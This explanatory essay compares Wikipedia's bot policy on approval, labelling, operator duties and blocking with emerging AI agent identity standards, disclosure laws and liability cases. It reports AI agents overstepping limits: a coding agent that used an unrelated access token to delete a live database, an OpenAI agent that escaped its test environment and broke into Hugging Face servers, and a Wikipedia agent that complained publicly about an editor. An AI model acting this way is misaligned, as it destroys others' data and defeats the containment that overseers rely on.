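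It is difficult to decide what counts as high-risk. Adding a signature is one of the least dangerous edits, but HagermanBot caused a dispute by adding thousands. A registry would need to treat a large number of minor actions as a risk in itself, as Wikipedia already does for mass article creation.

The third option is to approve an agent's permissions, meaning the actions that software will allow it to take. Libera.Chat's staff already judge bots in much the same way. An agent that has no permission to delete records won't gain it when its model is updated. There are also far fewer kinds of permission than tasks, so reviewers could reuse much of their work.

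Software doesn't always offer permissions as narrow as a reviewer would like. A request for comments, *[RFC] AI-assisted Bazel Fixer Bot*, proposed a bot to repair build files in LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for compiling programs. The bot needed permission to write to the project's code on GitHub and to propose changes, and the proposers acknowledged that both permissions were broader than necessary because GitHub offered nothing narrower. The bot would be able to write to any branch, or parallel version of the code, although they intended it to create branches only under a Google label. LLVM's administrators would have to rely on the proposers' description of the task for any limits that the permissions didn't enforce.

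Permissions also don't separate welcome edits from unwelcome ones. HagermanBot and a bot designed to vandalise discussions would both need permission to edit talk pages. Even so, permissions seem the best starting point for general-purpose agents, because they still apply when an agent's next task and next model are unknown. Human reviewers could then concentrate on permissions whose misuse would be hard to reverse and on agents that would use ordinary permissions at an unusual scale. They could decide how closely to look based on the operator's record.

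## Labels that show an edit was automated

The Bot Approvals Group's decision is useful to other editors only if they can tell which edits the approved bot made. Wikipedia's rules call for labels in several places, so an editor who looks into a strange change will probably see at least one.

### Wikipedia's layers of labelling

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, operators should name a bot's separate account after its task or themselves, usually with "Bot" at the end, as Bsoyka did with BsoykaBot. The name appears beside each edit in a page's history, so readers see it without looking anything up.

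Operators should not use the bot's account to reply to messages about the bot. Readers can therefore assume that a program made every edit under the bot's name and a person wrote the replies under the operator's name. TomWikiAssist blurred this distinction by answering questions about its own edits.

A bot's user page carries a standard notice that the account is a bot. The page also describes the bot's tasks, whether the bot runs by itself or with human help, and how often and how fast it runs. Each edit has a summary, a short note in the edited page's history that explains the change. Someone who notices that a link has changed can usually learn from the history alone that a bot changed it and why.

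When a bot makes an edit on another editor's orders, its operator must ensure that the bot publicly names that editor, typically in the edit summary, and has verified their identity by a method that is hard to fake, such as a Wikipedia login. The edit is therefore labeled with both the bot's name and the editor's. This is the policy's closest parallel to an AI agent that works for a user.

These labels depend on the bot being logged in. If its login lapses, it may keep editing without its name. Operators can prevent this with a login check, which Wikipedia calls an assertion, that makes the software reject any edit the bot attempts while logged out. The policy requires the check for new bots and for any bot that has previously edited while logged out. An equivalent for AI agents would be software that could not send a request without the agent's identifier, so that a fault would stop the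 agent instead of making it anonymous.

### What the bot flag does

Operators write most of these labels themselves, but only a bureaucrat can add the bot flag. The flag identifies the account as a bot and reduces scrutiny of its edits, because the default list of recent changes leaves them out. The policy asks operators to run unflagged bots more slowly, since their edits show up in the watchlists editors use to follow particular pages.

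Hiding bot edits helps volunteers check human ones. At the normal limit of 1,200 edits an hour, a single bot could fill the list of recent changes and bury the human edits. But if people could flag their own accounts, the flag would be most valuable to vandals, who could make just as many edits with hardly anybody seeing them.

The reduced scrutiny is reasonable because somebody has already reviewed the task and, usually, a trial before approving the bot. An identifier for AI agents shouldn't reduce scrutiny unless a similar review comes first.

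### Declared labels, verified labels and detection

A declared label is a statement by an agent or its operator that the agent is automated, such as the notice on TomWikiAssist's user page. The notice could not settle the suspicion that a person was posing as an agent, because a person could have written it just as easily.

A label is verified if other people can check it. ClueBot NG's name is a verified label because the bot has to log in to edit under that name, but the login identifies only the account that made the edit. Readers still rely on the Bot Approvals Group's review for any assurance that the bot is well designed.

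Detection means working out that software acted when there is no label. SecretSpectre did this by recognising machine-written prose. Websites can also look at technical traces. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, set up decoy websites and prompted six AI agents to visit them. The researchers could distinguish all six agents from humans and from one another using details of the network connection, the request and the browser. Attempts at disguise often made an agent easier to spot. The human visits came from the researchers' own machines, so detection might be harder on a busy site with a wide variety of visitors.

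A missing label does not show that a human acted. Meunier and Major (2026) write in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft standard for agents that sign their requests, that a site which sees no signature "has learned nothing about the sender". Most people's browsers don't sign requests, and neither do most agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed public documentation for 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025 in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. For 21 of them, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI. Six presented themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would.

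Suppose agents make 300 of every 1,000 visits to a site, and a third of those 300 visits carry a label. Agents would still make 200 of the 900 visits without a label, or more than one in five. Wikidata had the same problem with its unidentified bots.

### User-agent strings

The web's nearest equivalent to a bot's account name is the user-agent string, a line of text that a program sends with each request to identify itself. When ChatGPT fetches a page for someone, the string includes "ChatGPT-User".

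This name isn't tied to a login, and the sender can write anything in it. In the presentation *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, Chris Petrillo and Birgit Müller of the Wikimedia Foundation say that, as a result, it is hard to tell one bot from another and anyone can pretend to be a particular one. They report that bots account for 65% of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic, so its engineers often need to slow some of them down. If the engineers limit a bot by name, they may penalize an honest operator for an impostor's requests.

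An honest operator may also have a reason to send a misleading string. Many agents run on Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, and Meunier and Major point out that an agent may need to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly. The same string then has to both describe the browser software and name the agent.

If an operator publishes its network addresses, sites can check the name given in a request against the address it came from. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents had both a stable user-agent string and published addresses. This check works well for a large company, but small operators mostly rent servers from cloud providers, whose addresses pass between customers. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge.

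### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth is a method for giving agents a name that sites can check wherever the request comes from. It uses a pair of cryptographic keys. A signature made with the private key can be checked by anyone who has the public key, but only someone with the private key can make one. The process has three steps:

1. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, normally at a standard address on the operator's own website.
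2. The agent signs its request. The signature covers at least the site it is visiting and the address where the operator published the key. It also has an expiry time, which should be no more than 24 hours away.
3. The site fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature against it.

An impostor can copy the operator's web address into a request but cannot sign the request without the private key. If the agent signs only the minimum, anyone who intercepts the signature can reuse it for any page on the same site until it expires. Agents can reduce this risk by also signing the address of the page they want.

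Unlike a Wikipedia login, the signature works on sites where the agent has no account and whose owners have never heard of the operator. But it proves less than a login does. According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. It does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether it has permission to do what it is doing. An operator can also abandon one address and start again at another, so the method suits operators who want sites to recognise them.

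The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group on the subject. Its charter, published on the IETF page *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes tracking the reputation of bots and detecting bots that don't take part. The group started slowly. At its November 2025 meeting, several participants objected to the proposed documents and asked for a clearer account of the problem, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). *WebBotAuth Charter*, a set of IETF slides from the same week, acknowledged that the group had no clear view of its scope.

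The charter set April 2026 as the date for sending a finished specification to the IETF's leadership for approval. In September 2026, Meunier and Major's document had only just become an official working group draft and could still change considerably.

Companies have started signing their agents' requests before the standard is finished. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in the index that signed its requests. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for many sites, has created a category of signed agents. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* names ChatGPT Agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first members. In May 2026, Google published instructions for checking its signatures, according to its *Changelog*. Google still calls the feature experimental and signs only some Google-Agent requests, according to *Authenticate requests with Web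 Bot Auth (experimental)*. A site that refused unsigned requests from Google-Agent would therefore turn away genuine ones.

### What researchers proposed in 2024

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) had proposed something broader than a signature on web requests. Its agent identifiers would show whether an AI agent was involved in an interaction and, if necessary, which one. The paper left open which of an agent's outputs should carry the identifier, who should be able to see it, and whether it should identify a particular agent or only show that one was involved. An identifier on a bank transfer, for example, might be visible to the bank but not to the public.

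They also suggested attaching an "agent card" that might describe the underlying AI system, including test results and past incidents. The card might also list the agent's tools and permissions and name its developer, deployer and user. A site could then refuse an agent that did not meet its security standards, and a regulator investigating a scam could find out whom to ask. The researchers warned that detailed cards could expose users' private activities, and thought the amount of information should depend on the risk.

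Web Bot Auth provides part of the identifier, for web requests only. A May 2026 draft published through the IETF (2026) would add a "Signature Agent Card" with the agent's identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and keys. This resembles a Wikipedia bot's user page, which lists its task and editing rate, more than the card proposed in 2024 does. It seems a sensible place to start, because a site owner can immediately use the expected rate to spot problems, such as an agent that declares ten requests a minute but sends a thousand.

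Progress elsewhere is uneven. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed the available standards in *AI Identity* and judged authentication, or proving which software is connecting, the most mature part. They found no standard that could follow a chain of agents passing work from one to the next. They also cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. A company that uses shared keys may be unable to tell its own agents apart, and outsiders are even less likely to manage it.

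### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law adopted in July, postponed parts of the Act but left most of Article 50 unchanged, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026).

The EU AI Act's closest equivalent to Wikipedia's bot label is its rule for AI systems that interact directly with people. Developers, whom the Act calls providers, must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also make the output identifiable as AI-generated. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply with this second duty, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Breaches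 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI would probably apply to an agent that argued with editors on a talk page, but probably not to one that silently repaired links. Wikipedia would require a label for both.

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. As enacted, it bans using a bot online with intent to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot much as Wikipedia does, as an automated account whose actions are substantially not the result of a person.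 But it would not have covered TomWikiAssist's articles on forecasting, even without a notice, because the agent was neither selling anything nor seeking votes.

The United States had no federal law on AI identity when Otsuka and colleagues published their survey in April 2026. The European and Californian rules mainly protect people from deception. Telling someone "I am an AI" can satisfy a duty to disclose, but it doesn't help a site owner find out which agent is visiting or who operates it.

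### Does honest labelling pay?

On Wikipedia, honest labelling pays, because an approved bot gets the flag's privileges and an unapproved one risks a block.

On the open web, by contrast, operators often have an incentive to hide that their agents are automated. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from 4,705 popular sites in October 2026, changing only the name on the request. About 21% of sites refused requests labelled ChatGPT-User but accepted those labelled Chrome. Only 0.5% refused requests labelled Firefox. In tests of fewer sites over other connections, the refusal rate for ChatGPT-User was 16% from a home line and 12% from a data centre.

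A labelled agent may also receive a different page. One major news publisher served pages containing a bank's sponsored text to visitors with AI names, but not to ordinary browsers or to visitors using the name of Google's search crawler. Such cases were rare, and refusals were by far the bigger problem.

Many of the refusals seem to be aimed at impostors. Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's own page-fetching tool, which has published network addresses, to request 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation of it. The tool retrieved 77% of them and declined to fetch another 14%, while sites blocked only 2%. The test covered one company, and the tool's software differed from the imitation's in other ways, so verification may not explain the whole gap. But sites also refused visitors falsely using the name of Google's search crawler about as often as those using AI names,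 which also suggests that sites were refusing impostors.

This doesn't much help a hobbyist running an agent from home, who can label it honestly but can't prove the label is true. When the researchers used a full browser and labeled it ChatGPT-User, they lost access to 19% of the popular sites that had accepted it as Chrome. Unless other incentives outweigh that loss, operators have a reason not to label their agents honestly.

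Easier verification would remove part of that burden. Web Bot Auth requires a web address and some software, which are much easier to get than a block of network addresses. But a site owner who receives a valid signature from an unfamiliar address learns only a name. If sites admitted only names they already knew, large companies would benefit, but hobbyists would be no better off.

Some operators may also be reluctant to let sites link all their requests to one name. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for sites to separate wanted from unwanted bot traffic without linking a request to a particular sender. That could make more operators willing to take part, but a site owner with a complaint would still have nobody to contact.

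Honest operators also need a benefit that they would lose by posing as a person. For example, according to CHEQ, a company that sells protection against bots, the online shop host Shopify announced in May 2026 that agents with authenticated signatures could qualify for higher rate limits and certain actions. An agent that checks prices across thousands of products would then have good reason to sign its requests. Wikimedia offers a similar incentive by exempting approved bots from rate limits.

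Site owners can encourage operators to label their agents by not treating every labelled agent alike. Akamai, another company that delivers web pages, lets its customers allow, challenge, delay or block bots with valid signatures. A shop worried about the load on its servers could slow down an unfamiliar agent instead of refusing it, and raise the limit after a month without trouble. If the shop blocked all labelled agents, operators who wanted its prices would be better off disguising their agents as ordinary Chrome browsers.

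Higher rate limits are a safer reward than the reduced scrutiny Wikipedia gives bots. An online shop might let a signed agent request a hundred pages a minute but still check its orders for fraud, because proof of the agent's identity doesn't mean anyone has reviewed it.

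## The operator who answers for the bot

Labels let an editor trace a strange change to the account that made it. If the change was a mistake, Wikipedia holds the bot's operator responsible for explaining it and putting it right.

### What an operator owes

Wikipedia's bot policy makes the operator responsible for everything a bot contributes, and the bot's user page must prominently identify the operator's account. Editors without an account must register one before running a bot, so every operator has a talk page where others can leave messages.

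The operator also has to repair any damage the bot does. After a run as long as that of Bsoyka's bot, even a low error rate could leave hundreds of links to find and fix.

People with complaints should write to the operator first, and the operator should reply promptly and civilly. These conversations normally take place on Wikipedia. Operators may also take reports by email or on GitHub, but not exclusively, because GitHub requires a separate account and an email can reveal who is complaining. Operators who can't promise to answer every message must make sure somebody else will. Good communication is a condition of running a bot, so an operator can break the policy by ignoring people even if the bot's code is flawless.

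Operators keep these duties even when they share control of a bot. Some bots read their settings from a wiki page, where other editors can adjust them or switch a task off, but the operator still answers for every edit. If a bot has administrator rights, neglecting the bot counts as misuse of administrator tools and puts the operator's own position as an administrator at risk.

Because the Bot Approvals Group has authority only over bots, it can reconsider a bot's approval but can't discipline the operator. If an operator insults the people who complain, the matter goes to dispute resolution, the ordinary process for conflicts between editors. Wikipedia's community could already discipline its members before the bot policy existed. A registry of AI agents could likewise remove an agent from its list, but it would need somebody else, such as a court or a website's owner, to deal with an operator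 who behaved badly.

### Bots that take orders from other editors

Some bots act when another editor tells them to. Under the policy, such a bot should preferably use OAuth, a system that lets a program act through a person's account without that person's password. The edit then appears under the name of the editor who asked for it.

Running a bot from its editor's account won't work if the bot has powers that the editor lacks. The bot may then act from its own account if it meets the labelling rules on disclosure and verification, which require naming the editor and checking their identity. Sensitive actions may call for a stronger check. The policy also requires everyone who directs the bot to have the skill and knowledge to keep its actions within what the community has agreed.

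The arrangement resembles the chain of people behind a commercial AI agent. The bot's programmer is like the agent's developer, its operator is like the deployer, and the editor who gives the order is like the user. But on Wikipedia, one person is usually both programmer and operator, and the editor giving orders has a record on the same site. An AI agent's developer, deployer and user may be in three different countries and connected only by terms of service.

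Disclosure and verification would carry over to agents fairly well, since most deployers already ask users to log in. A site might not need the user's real name, as long as the deployer could find it later.

Users' competence is much harder to ensure. A Wikipedia operator can restrict a bot to a few experienced editors, but a company with millions of users can't examine them all. Many people use agents because they don't know how to do the task themselves. The deployer would have to make up for their inexperience, for instance by preventing the agent from deleting anything until the user had seen a list of what it would delete.

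### Four kinds of responsibility

When people call an operator "responsible" for a bot, they may mean any of four things:

- The operator is the **contact**, who receives complaints and has to reply.
- The operator **caused** the act, because it resulted from the operator's choices.
- The operator **owes repair**, and has to undo the damage or pay for it.
- The operator is **liable in law**, so a court can order the operator to pay compensation or stop doing something.

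For a conventional bot, these usually fall to the same person. Bsoyka specified the change to "NFL draft", launched the program, reads the messages about it and has to fix its mistakes. Legal liability hardly matters here, because a capitalization error doesn't injure anyone.

The operator's roles are easier to separate when the operator gives a general direction and the agent chooses each act, as with TomWikiAssist. The operator can still be the contact, since a person can read messages however autonomous the agent is. Under Wikipedia's rules, the operator is also responsible for repairing any damage from the bot's edits, regardless of whose idea they were.

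It is less clear who caused the edits. Bryan Jacobs set the agent to work on Wikipedia, but he apparently didn't choose the articles or write any of the text. Anthropic had trained the model, and OpenClaw's developers had written the software that let it act unattended. The edits depended on all of them, though none decided to create an article about Long Bets. Probably no one was legally liable, because an unwanted encyclopedia article rarely gives anyone grounds to sue.

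The legal question is sharper when an agent destroys a company's data. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a login problem while working on a test system. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database.

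A car rental business that lost its bookings would complain to PocketOS, and might never have heard of Cursor. PocketOS would probably owe its customers a remedy. But knowing whom to contact doesn't settle who should finally pay, because several parties contributed to the deletion. PocketOS had a powerful token in a file, Cursor had built the agent, and Anthropic had trained the model that used the token.

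### Should operators answer for acts they didn't choose?

There is a good case that operators should answer for their agents, because they decide to run the agent, set its task and give it access to other systems. They also benefit when the agent works. And somebody harmed by an agent shouldn't have to work out which company's software was at fault before getting a reply.

If operators answered only for acts they had chosen, they could also escape responsibility by choosing less. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the legal scholar Noam Kolt has found this problem in agency law, which governs people who act on others' behalf. A person's liability for an agent's wrongdoing depends on how much control that person exercises, so an operator might avoid liability by failing to control the agent at all. Under such a rule, Jacobs would have less to answer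 for than Bsoyka, who described every edit in advance.

Operators have two main objections: that they couldn't have foreseen what the agent did, and that the developer had more control over it.

Courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Blycha and colleagues cite *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the resulting explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that there was liability because it was foreseeable that a lamp would burn a child, even though the explosion was not.

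By the same reasoning, an operator should foresee that a coding agent might delete data, even if the operator doesn't foresee how the agent will reach it. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have already put deployers on notice that agents may exceed their instructions and do irreversible harm.

Deciding how broadly to define a kind of harm is difficult. If "the agent did something unwanted" counts as one kind, operators will answer for everything. Someone who tells an agent to edit an encyclopedia should expect some bad articles, but might not have expected it to use a blog to complain about an editor. Now that TomWikiAssist has done this, the next operator has less of an excuse for not expecting it.

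An operator can also foresee a risk, take every reasonable precaution and still cause harm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger that agents pose to other people. Suppose an agent causes €20,000 of damage once in every 5,000 tasks, however careful its operator is. The victim might get nothing under negligence law, because the operator did nothing wrong. Strict liability doesn't depend on fault, so the operator would pay an average of €4 a task, which a business could insure against or add to its prices.

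Strict liability seems fairer in that case, since the operator profits from the other 4,999 tasks. But a hobbyist who runs one agent can't spread the cost that way, and Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would discourage people from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

One objection to holding the operator responsible for an agent is that the developer controls the underlying model, which the operator usually can't retrain. British law on self-driving cars gives this objection some support. According to a policy brief by interface, a think tank, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in charge of a car from criminal liability for how it drives itself, and the manufacturer or software developer is liable instead.

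A self-driving car only drives, however, whereas the operator of a general-purpose agent chooses its task and permissions. If the agent has trouble logging in, the developer has more influence over whether it looks for a way around the problem, while the operator has more influence over whether it finds a token that can delete the live database.

Kolt proposes dividing liability according to how well each party could have prevented the harm and could pay for it. That seems a sensible way to decide who finally pays, but companies could argue over it for years, and the victim needs someone to deal with in the meantime. The operator should therefore be the contact and the first to owe repair, with a right to recover the cost from the developer if the model was at fault. That right would be of little use to a hobbyist facing a large company's lawyers. The objection about control does not apply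 if the operator and the developer are the same company, as they were when OpenAI's agents edited Wikipedia.

### Liability law in late 2026

According to Otsuka and colleagues, no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents as of April 2026. Courts have to apply older law, and so far they have been unwilling to let companies blame their software.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading statements by its chatbot. It called the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "remarkable". In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users could check the answers for themselves (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*).

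Both cases concerned what a company's own system told the public. Contracts made by software raise a different problem, because a court may need to know what somebody intended. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading software had bought and sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the trades after considering what the programmer had known. This approach worked because the software followed fixed rules. Blycha and colleagues doubt that it would work for an agent whose actions bear little relation to what its programmer had in mind.

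**England and Wales.** The most detailed guidance is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which a panel of barristers, other lawyers and academics published in July 2026. It isn't binding, but judges may well follow it. The panel concluded that existing law can deal with most harm that AI causes unintentionally. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the panel thought a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

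The developer's risk of liability grows as the system needs less human input. But the panel thought developers would be liable for a bad actor's misuse of a general-purpose model only in extreme circumstances. Victims who ignored warnings or failed to step in when errors appeared might receive less compensation.

An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongdoing without having done anything wrong. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains that English law doesn't extend this rule to AI systems because they aren't legal persons. A claimant would usually have to show that a person or company was at fault. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) suggests that the fault may lie more in how people designed, tested or deployed the system than in what it produced.

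Some duties stay with a business whatever tools or contractors it uses. In those cases, the deployer would answer to the victim first and could then seek a contribution from the developer, according to Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). A similar arrangement would suit a registry. The UKJT left open how the law should treat agents that carry out long series of steps alone, and how to divide the blame when several AI systems contribute to the damage.

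American courts may be more willing to treat an AI agent like an employee. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) considers it plausible that courts could extend employers' liability to cover AI agents acting for their designers or users, but there is no settled rule yet. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) still found essential gaps in December, especially in the liability of model developers.

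The White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but experts doubt that current law covers agents that go rogue, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Members of Congress were drafting bills in October. An executive order in June directed prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. The laws it relies on generally require intent, so they apply more clearly to a criminal who sends an agent to steal data than to an operator whose agent breaks in unprompted.

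California is testing how far a developer has to answer for such an agent. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Heалleges that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance and wants a judge to make the company change them and give up any profits from them.

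The attorney general answers the foreseeability objection by saying that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the allegation is true, OpenAI will find it hard to present the Hugging Face attack as a surprise. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

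The case may not help much with agents like TomWikiAssist. OpenAI both developed and ran the agent in that case, so the court won't have to divide responsibility between a developer and a separate operator.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to makers of defective software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Someone injured by an agent could therefore claim against its manufacturer without proving carelessness, but would still have to show that the agent was defective. That may be difficult if the agent worked as designed and made a bad choice.

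Companies are already reacting to the uncertainty. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that it might face claims over its agents' actions even when a customer had configured or supervised the agents, as Blycha and colleagues report. Some banks have begun blocking outside agents from customers' accounts, partly because nobody has agreed who is liable if something goes wrong.

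A registry could give a claimant a name to start with, though it couldn't settle these questions. Its record of an agent's permitted tasks would also be useful evidence if the operator later denied authorising an action. The record wouldn't necessarily protect an operator who had registered a harmless-sounding purpose. Blycha and colleagues, who favour registration, accept that a defendant's own document can't determine what a reasonable person would have foreseen.

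### Tying an agent to a person or company

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity binding" for connecting an agent to a legal person. Someone first authenticates the identity of a person or company, then links that identity to the agent, to one running copy of it or to a particular action. An agent's phone call, for example, might carry a tag identifying whoever controls the agent, so that police could trace a scam.

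A Wikipedia bot's page links the bot to its operator's Wikipedia account, but the operator may never have given a real name. Identity binding goes further and establishes the operator's legal identity, though nobody has to publish it. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for legal action. A website might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent. A working contact address would be enough for most disputes, so a registry could publish the address and keep the legal name private.

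Chan and colleagues don't treat the person named as fully responsible for what the agent does. If an employee uses an agent at work, the company and a manager who reviews the agent's actions may share the responsibility. An insurer might also take on some of it. However, existing login systems generally have no place to record anyone except the user.

An identity shows who is behind an agent, but it doesn't show what that person allowed the agent to do. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed "authenticated delegation" to supply both. It builds on OAuth and on the technology behind "Log in with Google" buttons, and works roughly as follows:

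1. The user logs in with an identity provider, which issues a signed token that identifies the user.
2. The agent has a separate token that identifies it as an agent and describes it.
3. The user signs a third token, which links the other two and states what the agent may do and for how long.
4. The agent presents its credentials to a website, which checks the signatures, the expiry date and the permissions before it accepts a request.

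Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train to Lyon for less than €200. Software could turn the request into a rule that permits one purchase from a railway company, up to that amount, before midnight. If the agent tried to buy a phone, the shop could see that the user hadn't authorised the purchase. But a train ticket for the wrong day would pass every check, and the user and the deployer would still have to argue about who should pay.

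This does much of what Wikipedia requires when one editor directs another's bot. The website can verify who gave the order and see that an agent is carrying it out, which it can't do if the agent logs in with the user's password. But no token can show that the user is competent to direct the agent.

The booking agent might hand the payment to a second agent. Otsuka and colleagues explain that each handover should narrow the permissions. The second agent might be allowed to pay the railway €140 but not to spend the remaining €60 elsewhere. Without a standard for tracking these handovers, the railway may be unable to trace the payment to the person who asked for the ticket.

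A scientific consensus on AI safety that followed a May 2026 meeting in Singapore includes traceable identity among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the consensus. Under this principle, each agent should have a unique identifier that others can verify, along with credentials that expire, permit only specified actions and can't be transferred. People dealing with the agent could then check what it is, investigators could trace its actions, and somebody could intervene if it caused harm.

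Several companies share the work of achieving this. The model's developer reports significant changes to the model, and the agent's developer builds the system that issues credentials. The deployer manages those credentials, and the cloud provider ties them to the computers where the agent is supposed to run. This division makes technical sense because each company does what it is best placed to do. But four companies are worse for somebody with a complaint than one operator with a talk page, because each company can refer the complaint to another. A registry could avoid this by requiring every entry to name one operator who must reply, whichever company is at fault.

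## Stopping a bot and withdrawing its approval

A conscientious operator will stop a faulty bot as soon as somebody reports the fault. Wikipedia's editors also have ways to stop a bot themselves when its operator is unavailable or insists that the bot is right.

### From a message to a block

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, editors have five remedies, listed here roughly from mildest to most severe:

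1. An editor writes to the operator, on the operator's talk page or the bot's.
2. An editor presses the stop button that many bots have on their user pages, or changes a setting on a page that the bot checks.
3. An administrator blocks the bot's account.
4. Editors re-examine the bot's approval for a task, which can end with the approval revoked or with new conditions.
5. A bureaucrat removes the bot flag.

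For a small bug, a message to the bot's operator is normally enough. If a bot is doing serious damage, an editor should try the stop button first and then talk to the operator. If there is no button, or the matter is urgent, the editor can ask on the administrators' noticeboard for the bot to be blocked, and must tell the operator about the discussion.

In a simple setup, the bot reads its control page before each edit and continues only if it finds the word "run". Any editor can stop the bot before its next edit by replacing that word, and an administrator can restrict who edits the page if vandals abuse it. An operator can also give each task its own switch, so that a fault in one doesn't stop the others. A block, however, usually stops everything the account does, so some operators run each task from a separate account.

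Administrators may block a bot that runs without approval, breaks the terms of its approval, or edits while logged out or from the wrong account. If they only suspect an account of running an unapproved bot, they should use an indefinite "soft" block, which stops the account but lets its owner edit from another. Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, administrators use blocks to prevent damage, not to punish, so they have no reason to keep a bot blocked after its operator has fixed the bug that led to the block.

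A blocked account can usually still edit its own talk page, so the operator can explain or appeal there. This worked less well with TomWikiAssist, which used its talk page to complain about an editor.

A block stops a bot immediately, while re-examining its approval determines whether it should run again. Removing the bot's flag takes away its privileges and exposes its edits to normal scrutiny, but doesn't by itself stop the bot.

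### Expiry and appeals

A bot also loses its approvals and its flag if neither it nor its operator has done anything on Wikipedia for two years. The operator gets a week's notice before this happens. An operator who comes back after that has to apply again.

The inactivity rule applies only when both the bot and its operator are inactive, so it clears out abandoned bots but misses a bot that is still running after its operator has left. Editors would have to ask for a re-examination of that bot on the grounds that nobody was answering messages. An unattended agent that is still working would be a bigger worry than a dormant one, so a registry could ask operators to confirm their contact details every few months and suspend the entries of those who don't reply.

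If the Bot Approvals Group declines a request, the operator can appeal on the bots noticeboard, which is also the place for requests to re-examine approved bots. Members of the group can mediate if an operator and other editors disagree about whether a bot has stayed within its task.

The policy sets no deadline for these discussions. A volunteer can tolerate having a bot idle for a month, but a company whose agents lost access to every participating site might go out of business in that time. A registry would need to hear appeals within days, or impose only short suspensions until it had heard them.

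### Pages that refuse bots

Editors can also keep a bot off a single page without stopping it elsewhere. Geiger recounts how this method grew out of the HagermanBot dispute. The editor Rich Farmbrough thought Hagerman had read the signature guideline correctly but should still let people opt out, because bots ought to be "better behaved than people". The opt-out list became Hagerman's best defence. Complaints kept arriving, but people who could avoid the bot by adding a name to the list had little reason to keep arguing.

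About a week later, editors were discussing PocKleanBot, which sent people messages asking them to clean up articles they had worked on. Its operator had started it without approval, and it was promptly banned. Many editors wanted it to message only people who had signed up, but the operator thought it would be useless without unsolicited messages. Farmbrough again suggested an opt-out, and this time created a template called "nobots" that could work for any bot.

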